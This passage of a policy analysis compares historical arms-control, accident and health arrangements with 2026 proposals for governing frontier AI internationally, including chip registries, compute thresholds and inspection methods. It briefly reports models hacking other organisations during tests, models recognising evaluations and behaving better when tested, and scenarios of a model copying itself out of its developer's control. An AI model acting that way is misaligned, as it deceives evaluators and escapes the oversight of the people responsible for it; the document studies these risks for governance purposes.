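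Companies also share some information among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could be the quickest warning system, since engineers can warn each other without going through a foreign ministry. But the exchanges are private, so outsiders cannot tell how often members warn each other or what they leave out. The Forum also had no Chinese members when it made the agreement.

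In September 2026 President Trump brought technology executives to the White House, where they signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). Moral obligations are among the weakest, and these companies, unlike the biologists of 1974, are competing for customers.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Unusually, governments and companies signed the same text. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Early press reports counted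 six countries and ten companies, and two weeks later Macron claimed 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders, so the list has evidently been growing.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

The signatories made three main commitments:

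- They will develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will also publish the results that are not sensitive, in a standard format and in one shared place.
- Developers will disclose what their models can do and the known risks. They will also maintain a way to shut a model down, including during training and when only their own staff are using it.
- Governments and companies will share timely information about serious incidents and warning signs, and governments will give whistleblowers a confidential way to report dangers.

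The shutdown commitment is the most valuable for safety, because it covers models that the public has never seen. Other commitments let signatories do little. Developers promise to support independent testing only "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough. On incidents, the signatories will only explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The commitments include no deadlines or shared limits on risk.

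Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the Call's contents but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. The history of earlier norms mostly supports him. Biologists and exporters followed informal rules for decades largely because someone could refuse them a grant or a licence. Macron seems to want something similar. He argued in November that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a market. This is only a suggestion so far, but if the European Union adopted it, the Call would matter a great deal to Google and Meta.

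### Calls for a global framework

On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They wanted companies to accept compulsory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*.

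The appeal followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the United States, China, Britain and France had not endorsed it and that the text does not specify the thresholds.

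At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. It would include independent oversight, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot yet do this work. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted something more concrete for small states. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's model in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of the sale.

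Some of this can be done in a year. Governments wrote the nuclear accident convention in a few months in 1986, though it covered only one narrow duty. A duty to share reports of serious AI incidents might be agreed on a similar schedule. Independent oversight of advanced models would almost certainly take longer, because it would need the consent of the two countries that build most of them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to persuade governments.

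The United States is the more openly opposed of the two. The Trump administration rejects global controls on AI and prefers self-regulation and deals with Beijing. It objects to other governments having a say rather than to controls as such. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, according to SecurityWeek.

China says it wants global rules and that AI must stay under human control. It also opposes stretching the idea of "national security" to cover AI, a complaint about American chip controls. But it signed neither the September appeal nor the Paris Call, and it has not publicly offered to let foreigners inspect its data centres. WAICO lets China champion international governance while giving up little of its own freedom of action. An agency with inspectors would be a much better test of how far its support goes.

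### Proposals for an agency with powers

The best-known proposal is *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023 by Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies released their models. They wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

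In June 2026, Altman asked for something much weaker than an inspectorate. At a summit of the G7, a group of large democracies, he said that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails and that safety should not be left to technology companies.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates the jobs that people tend to bundle into an "IAEA for AI" and divides them among four possible institutions.

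| Proposed institution | Its job | Precedent | Main difficulty | Nearest thing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on benefits and risks | The UN's climate science panel | Politics; thin evidence | The UN scientific panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, possibly monitor compliance | The IAEA; the UN's civil aviation agency | Getting countries to join; keeping up with the technology | Nothing with power to monitor |
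| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | The same models can do harm | WAICO, in part |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI safer | CERN, the physics laboratory | Access to models; taking experts away from companies | The institute network, in part |

The last column suggests that governments have begun with the jobs that nobody has much reason to resist. Monitoring is the exception. Ho and colleagues expected it to be very difficult between rival powers, but thought it might be possible because the United States and China could both want protection from unsafe systems.

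Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, explains in more detail why a country would join. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he proposes an International AI Agency, which would check whether each country regulates its frontier developers properly, and a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries without the agency's approval could not import the most advanced AI chips. Like the IAEA, the agency would also help its members benefit from the technology.

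He would build the agency in stages. National institutes would first test frontier models, as they now do, and then agree on common safeguards through their network and the AI summits. Compliance monitoring would come next, then trial inspections of data centres. The chip agreement would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number, then record who holds each chip and add random audits.

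The plan has good leverage over most countries, since few can make advanced chips or do without them. It has much less over the United States and China, the two that matter most. The United States designs the best chips and is very unlikely to deny them to itself. China has already lost access to many of them and is building its own, so a threat to cut it off has less force. Nvidia, the leading American designer, reported that by early 2026 it was effectively shut out of China's data centre market, which had helped its competitors there build up their own customers.

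Another weakness is that the agency would depend on national rules that can change with an election. Belfield's proposal built on an American executive order that required companies to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration strengthened federal oversight again only after the Mythos model appeared in 2026.

### What inspectors could check

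Chips would be the easiest thing for an AI agency to count. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' lists has 6 to 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield. Inspectors could start with the makers' sales records, choose registered chips at random and ask the owners to show them. Smugglers could supply fakes or copy serial numbers, so the chips would eventually need built-in features that prove their identity.

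Large data centres are also hard to hide because they take years to build, draw a great deal of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. Belfield's paper projects that the largest training run of 2030 could need five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. But inspectors cannot tell from a building's size what is happening inside, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Acheson and Lilienthal rejected inspection of national nuclear plants in 1946 for much the same reason.

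To identify a training run, inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing without learning a company's secrets. One method is to send a random chip a mathematical puzzle that it can answer quickly only if it is idle. If the owner says the chip is idle but it answers late, somebody may be using it for a secret run. Yonadav Shavit proposed another method in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and the developer would give inspectors a record of the whole run. Inspectors could then repeat a few short stretches of the training and see whether they got the same result.

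*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. A cheat might defeat one method but would struggle to defeat all six. Baker and his colleagues also warn that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment. They think governments could eventually verify such agreements, but don't claim that they could do so now.

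Model tests would be the hardest of the four to turn into a treaty obligation. An inspector can confirm that a company ran an agreed test, and a digital fingerprint of the model's file can show whether the company later released the same version. The result is harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes a test could behave better than it would in ordinary use, a problem that does not arise when inspecting plutonium. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people.

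### Copies, efficiency and secrets

Inspectors could monitor the expensive process of training a model and still lose track of the model itself. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who steals it can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Once a developer has published a model for download, no agency can recall the copies. The Paris Call acknowledges the danger that users can also remove a published model's safeguards, but it offers no remedy.

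Efficiency gains would steadily weaken a limit based on computing power. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. Some of that fall comes from better chips, but this example assumes for simplicity that all of it comes from better methods. Suppose a rule covers training runs of 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that several governments had considered by 2024. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a 100-day run at that threshold would need about 29,000 chips.

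Suppose a country has a million registered chips and moves enough of them to a hidden site. Inspectors pick 100 registered chips at random and ask to see them.

| Years after the rule starts | Operations needed for the same model | Chips for a 100-day run | Chance that inspectors find a chip missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 95% |
| 2 | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 25% |
| 4 | 10²⁴ | 290 | 3% |

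After four years, inspectors would need to check about 10,000 chips to restore a 95% chance. Lowering the threshold would keep the rule relevant but would also cover many more harmless users. The same million chips could host about 35 of the original runs at once, or about 3,500 of the later ones.

Inspection would still be useful if the most powerful models continue to need the most computing power, because inspectors watching the largest sites would learn of new dangers first. In this example, governments would have four years to patch software or stockpile vaccines before the same model needed only 290 chips. Belfield assumes that progress will keep requiring ever larger training runs, but he concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if better methods, or training spread over many small sites, made large data centres unnecessary.

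Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle to overcome, because the information that would prove compliance is often what a rival most wants to steal. American and Chinese officials would each worry that the other side's inspectors were learning how to build better models. Military data centres would be even more sensitive. The START treaties avoided this problem by letting inspectors count missiles without taking them apart. For AI, the equivalent would be a monitoring device that both governments could examine beforehand and that reported only whether a run broke the rule. The United States and China could develop one together without founding an agency, and an agency could do little to check either of them until they had.

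## The cases compared

Most proposals for governing AI internationally borrow from one or two older arrangements, and the lessons they draw depend heavily on which ones. Someone who starts from the response to Chernobyl will conclude that a disaster can produce a treaty in months, while anyone working from the Biological Weapons Convention will expect governments to cheat on anything that nobody inspects.

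The table compares fourteen arrangements. Time to agreement runs from the prompting event to the signing, adoption or announcement. If there was no such event, it runs from the first serious proposal.

| Arrangement | Prompt | Time to agreement | Members | Main obligation | Who checks | Hardest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, agreed 1956, opened 1957 | Eisenhower's proposal | 3 years | 180 | Accept safeguards on nuclear material | Inspectors | Iran since June 2025 | No check of its most enriched uranium for 17 months |
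| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | 8 months | 2 | Keep the line working | Each side tests the line | Six-Day War, 1967 | Cleared up misunderstandings, but also carried a threat |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Wider arms talks | About 2 years | 2 | Report unexplained nuclear incidents | Nobody | Soviet false alarm, 1983 | No sign that Moscow reported it |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Run of collisions | 4 years | 2 | Keep clear; no mock attacks | Yearly review by the navies | Hostility after 1979 | Some violations, but both navies changed their practices |
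| Biological treaty, 1972 | British proposal | 4 years | 189 | No biological weapons | Nobody | Secret Soviet programme | Huge violation that defectors exposed |
| Genetic engineering rules, 1975 | Scientists' warning | 7 months | About 150 scientists, then NIH-funded laboratories | Match precautions to risk | Funders and universities | None severe | Good compliance; harm prevented unknown |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1978 | Indian nuclear test | 4 years | 48 | Attach conditions to exports | National licensing offices | American pressure to exempt India, 2008 | Members waived their main rule |
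| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | Chernobyl | 5 months | 136 | Report releases that may cross borders | Neighbours' monitoring stations | Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | No country admitted to it |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Senators' proposal | 4 years | 2 | Exchange required notices | Line test every two hours | War in Ukraine | Launch notices survive; most other data stopped |
| Chemical treaty, 1993 | Iraqi gas attacks; end of the Cold War | Over 20 years | 193 | Destroy chemical weapons | Inspectors | Syria | All declared stocks destroyed; Syria hid some |
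| US–China crisis lines, from 1998 | Taiwan Strait confrontation | 2 years | 2 | None to answer a call | Nobody | Balloon incident, 2023 | China refused the call |
| Health regulations, 2005 | SARS | 2 years | Nearly every country | Report serious outbreaks within 24 hours | WHO, partly from unofficial reports | COVID-19 | Faster first warning, then delays |
| Cyber pledge, 2015 | American charges and threat of sanctions | 16 months | 2 | No hacking for commercial gain | Security companies | Trade dispute, 2018 | Intrusions fell, then Washington alleged violations |
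| AI incident channel, 2026 | Mythos and fear of misuse | 5 days | 2 | Not published | Not published | None yet | Not announced as open by 5 December 2026 |

### Does progress need a crisis?

Governments can make these arrangements without a crisis. Five of the fourteen followed a sudden shock: the Moscow–Washington hotline, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the nuclear accident convention, the US–China lines and the health regulations. The chemical treaty is a mixed case. The other eight came out of warnings, small incidents, threats or ordinary diplomacy, unless one counts Hiroshima as the shock behind the IAEA.

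The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that governments seldom accept intrusive measures without a disaster. The IAEA got wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work only after its inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme. But the inspections under the START treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention owed at least as much to the end of the Cold War as to any disaster, so better relations between rivals can apparently also lead governments to accept such measures.

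Crises also lead to little change. The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979 led to no inspections. Official figures put deaths from COVID-19 at over 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Yet Wilkinson and colleagues note that commitments on vaccines and funding are either missing from the Pandemic Agreement governments later adopted or non-binding.

When governments did move quickly after a shock, someone had usually begun work on the measure beforehand. The idea of a hotline dated from four years before the missile crisis. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on accidents before Chernobyl, and WHO members had been discussing new rules for eight years when SARS spread. This is probably the most useful pattern in the table, because people can prepare a draft in advance even though they cannot choose when a crisis comes.

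### Do limited arrangements grow?

Hotlines and pledges have rarely grown into agencies, as some people hope, or taken an agency's place, as others fear. The hotline is still a hotline after 63 years, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group still has no treaty. The clearest growth was in the duties to send notices about missiles and accidents, which eventually needed permanent offices in Washington and Moscow, though those offices still belong to the two governments.

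Limited arrangements mostly work alongside standing agencies. For example, the nuclear suppliers' export rules rely on IAEA inspectors, and the inspectors benefit when a country must accept inspection before it can buy a reactor.

The biological weapons treaty is the best evidence for the fear that a weak agreement hinders a stronger one. After Britain separated biological from chemical weapons in the negotiations, states agreed on a biological treaty in four years, but without inspectors. The chemical treaty, which provided for inspectors, took two more decades. But Moscow would not have accepted inspectors in 1972, so the alternative was probably no biological treaty.

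Governments often want to keep an arrangement informal because they can reach it quickly and quietly, without asking a parliament to ratify it, and can later change or drop it more easily than a treaty. They use informal agreements for important subjects too, and ended the Cuban missile crisis with one.

*The new terrain of global governance*, which presents data on the memberships of 195 countries, finds that organisations founded without a binding agreement make up a third of those now operating and are about as large as formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal found that informal bodies were smaller on average, but they excluded any body with a permanent secretariat, so the two datasets cover different sets of bodies. In both, informal bodies are too common to be treated as a stage that governments will inevitably outgrow.

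### Permanent offices and useful work

A standing agency can also stay open after it stops doing anything useful. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international organisations that were meant to promote free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations omitted it or listed it as inactive. For the rest, she used a model that predicts trade between countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. She called an active organisation a "zombie" if its members traded less than the model predicted.

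By this measure, about 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, went dormant four months after its founding in 1988. It later held meetings until 1994, then did not meet in full again until 2012.

Gray argues that an organisation remains active if it can attract good staff and they have enough independence to act. The host city also affects recruitment. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its headquarters in Guyana when the country was fairly prosperous, then struggled to fill senior posts as Guyana became poorer and its capital more violent.

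Trade is a convenient but rough test of an organisation, since its members may trade little for reasons no secretariat can fix. An organisation can also fail at its first job and do well at another. According to work that Gray cites, the West African bloc ECOWAS achieved little on trade but became the continent's most effective regional peacekeeper. Gray tested no security bodies, and notes that they are more likely to be dormant by design until needed. An unused hotline is therefore weaker evidence of failure than an inactive trade office, because there may have been no emergency.

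Formal organisations can also cease to exist. *Death of international organizations* finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 are gone. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record to tell a temporary lull from a real decline. This comparison would be a sensible way to monitor the new AI bodies, including the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which had 29 signatories before it had published a record of any work.

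Among the cases in the table, permanence helped most when an agency had to wait. The OPCW kept its list of unanswered questions about Syria for a decade, and the IAEA did much the same, until a new Syrian government let their inspectors in. A one-time conference could hardly have done this. But permanence did not help either agency overcome the old government's resistance, and the IAEA's long experience has not got it back into Iran's enrichment sites.

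### Checking and punishing

The broadest evidence on treaties supports enforcement over verification. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined earlier research on whether treaties work. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's account on Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. About 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to a co-author interviewed in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* Hoffman and colleagues converted the results to a common scale to pool outcomes as different as trade and child labour.

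Only treaties on trade and finance had a measurable effect in the intended direction. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties outside trade and finance did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, and may do harm.

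That conclusion is too strong for the arrangements in the table. Half of them have only two members, and the analysis covered only treaties with more than two. Its four design categories do not single out inspectors who can visit a site and take samples, so it is weak evidence about the IAEA or the OPCW. Success is also hard to measure when the event to be prevented would rarely happen anyway.

Enforcement clauses may also seem more effective than they are. A government that expects to break a treaty has good reason to avoid one with penalties, so treaties with penalties may attract members that would have complied anyway.

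Two other findings bear on AI. Treaties did better when fewer countries negotiated them, perhaps because negotiators at large conferences weaken the text until everyone can accept it. This is mildly encouraging for a two-country channel. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves change behaviour. Alternatively, governments may behave well while people are watching and then gradually return to their old behaviour, which would fit the American account of the 2015 cyber pledge.

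The cases suggest that enforcement needs some way to find violations, but that verification can be useful even without enforcement. Nobody could punish the Soviet biological weapons programme while it was secret. IAEA inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration in 1992, which was valuable to its neighbours even though nobody was willing to force the country to comply.

The enforcement that worked was mostly domestic, through research grants and export licences. No outside body can punish the United States or China in this way, so the realistic way to enforce limits on frontier AI is for each government to control its own companies, with verification to reassure the other. Arrangements that serve both sides' immediate interests need less enforcement and verification. A yearly meeting of admirals could achieve so much because neither navy wanted a collision.

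### What sixty years of peace can prove

All these comparisons have a selection problem. We mostly study crises that did not end in nuclear war and arrangements that lasted long enough to leave records.

A long peace is weak evidence that a hotline works. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war without a hotline is 1% a year, and that a good hotline would halve it. The chance of getting through 60 years without a war would be 55% if the hotline were useless and 74% if it worked. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should end up only about 57% confident that the hotline had worked. Even this small shift is open to doubt, since a nuclear war might have left nobody to make the comparison.

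Comparing members with non-members can mislead in a similar way. For example, 60 of 100 countries might follow a rule with or without a treaty, while the other 40 would break it either way. If 50 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 join the treaty, 83% of members will follow the rule, compared with 25% of non-members. The treaty will look very effective even though it changed no country's behavior.

Political scientists call this screening, meaning that the treaty sorts countries by how they would behave anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies to a critic who had raised the problem. It accepts that selection bias is real but argues that a treaty can both screen and constrain countries, so evidence of screening does not show that a treaty has no effect. That seems right, so a simple comparison of members and non-members cannot show whether a treaty constrains its members.

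The table is biased towards arrangements that became famous, often because of a dramatic success or scandal. It omits the joint American and Russian warning centre agreed in 2000 because the centre never opened. Treaties without inspectors may also look more effective than they are, since some violations remain secret. The best evidence comes from moments when someone can trace a message or a rule to a decision, such as Johnson's 1967 message about the American carriers.

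### Draft the treaty before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding rules for AI are close to impossible for now. Washington and Beijing both put national advantage first, and private companies hold most of the money and information. They therefore advise governments to prepare for an AI crisis that could make agreement possible, an approach they call "second-best". They base the advice on three cases.

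- The financial crisis of 2007–08 is their main success. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the panic spread, and central banks already had emergency powers. Governments then strengthened international oversight and made banks hold more capital. Poorer countries suffered too but had little say in the new rules.
- WannaCry was a piece of ransomware, software that locks a computer's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had the job.
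- COVID-19 is their warning, because governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines instead of coordinating.

They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the harm is undeniable and affects all the major powers about equally. It also helps if the field already has respected experts and a body that can coordinate.

Three cases are too few to establish four conditions, and the table gives evidence against the equal-harm condition. Chernobyl hurt the Soviet Union most and it was obvious who was to blame, but governments adopted a convention within five months. SARS also began with a cover-up by one country. Equal harm may matter more for expensive reforms, like the banking rules, than for a narrow duty to send a warning.

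Wilkinson and colleagues' practical advice is stronger than the theory behind it. They want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now. Each draft would settle the main obligations and include separate parts that negotiators could add or drop to suit the crisis. Existing bodies would carry out the agreements. Governments would also agree in advance on red lines, meaning risks that nobody should accept, and on what happens if someone crosses one.

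The United States had drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol covering gases called HFCs years before countries agreed on one in Kigali in 2016. No sudden disaster prompted the agreement, so a draft can evidently be useful without a crisis.

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty might still agree on a draft, which is easier to discuss because it commits nobody to anything yet. The draft could still be written for the wrong emergency, and governments may refuse even to discuss limits on their own military systems. But drafting takes so little effort that it would be worthwhile even if most drafts were never used.

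### File the plans, start a hotline or found an agency

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is less willing to wait for a crisis, because an AI accident could be too severe or move too fast for governments to learn from it. Nuclear and health officials built their systems by learning from decades of accidents. AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm and leave unclear how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention failed.

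Mengesha proposes a registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They would not have to agree on a joint plan. The authority would compare the filings, point out gaps and run exercises.

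A developer might plan to shut down its service worldwide if someone stole its model, while a hospital group might plan to rely on that same service during a cyberattack. Neither plan looks wrong on its own, so someone would have to read both to notice the conflict.

Mengesha supports the idea with an experiment on climate cooperation, in which players had to jointly contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough, even though everyone would have been better off cooperating. Mengesha thinks people would be more willing to do their share if they could see one another's plans. That is plausible, but a registry would show only what organisations say they will do.

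Mengesha admits that some participants might file impressive plans they could not carry out, and suggests they post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. Companies would probably resist, because a public trigger limits their freedom and a bond ties up money. The registry's main advantage is that one country, or a few companies, could start it without waiting for the United States and China.

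Karson and Koh would start with a hotline between the United States and China, without waiting for better incident reporting at home. The table supports them on timing, because two-country arrangements are generally quicker, and nothing in it suggests that a hotline prevents stronger measures later. The unanswered calls to Beijing are the main reason to expect little from a hotline alone.

Others, including the leaders of Finland and Norway, want countries to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The best arguments for starting now are that hiring inspectors and working out methods takes years, and that a two-country channel gives everyone else no voice. But an agency that the United States and China refused to join could not inspect most of the frontier models, and it might well become one of Gray's zombies, organizations that keep operating but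 make little progress toward their goals.

These proposals compete for officials' attention more than they conflict. A hotline needs plans for its staff to follow, and an agency would need a draft treaty. Which one governments adopt first matters mainly if they treat it as enough.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments ran most of the dangerous programmes in the table, while private companies build most frontier AI. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest data centre operators would invest $527 billion in 2026, about a thousand times the IAEA's regular budget. Regulators often cannot hire experts comparable to those at the companies, or make a company hand over its test results. Banking may be a better model than nuclear power, because banks are also private and secretive, and national regulators enforce the international standards on them.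 But those regulators had legal powers over banks long before 2008, and few governments have similar powers over AI developers.

Speed is a second difference. Under the health regulations, a government can take three days to warn the WHO, whereas WannaCry spread around the world in one day. Many organisations had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the first day by registering a web address. In a fast AI incident, direct contact between engineers will probably matter more than direct contact between presidents.

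It may also be unclear who caused an incident, or whether anyone meant to. The Swedes traced Chernobyl's cloud within hours using air filters and weather maps, but investigators took longer to link WannaCry to North Korea. An AI agent might also cause an incident by doing something nobody told it to do. Mengesha points out that AI harms also lack the clear categories of a nuclear accident or a disease. If a model escaped its developer's control but did no damage, officials could argue for days about whether that was an emergency. A treaty that required proof of fault would be slow in such cases, so a duty to report should depend on what happened, with blame settled later.

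Finally, the nuclear analogy is weakest when it comes to copying. The IAEA's methods depend on material that is scarce and hard to make, but people can copy a finished model, much as they can keep a bacterium in a small vial and multiply it later.
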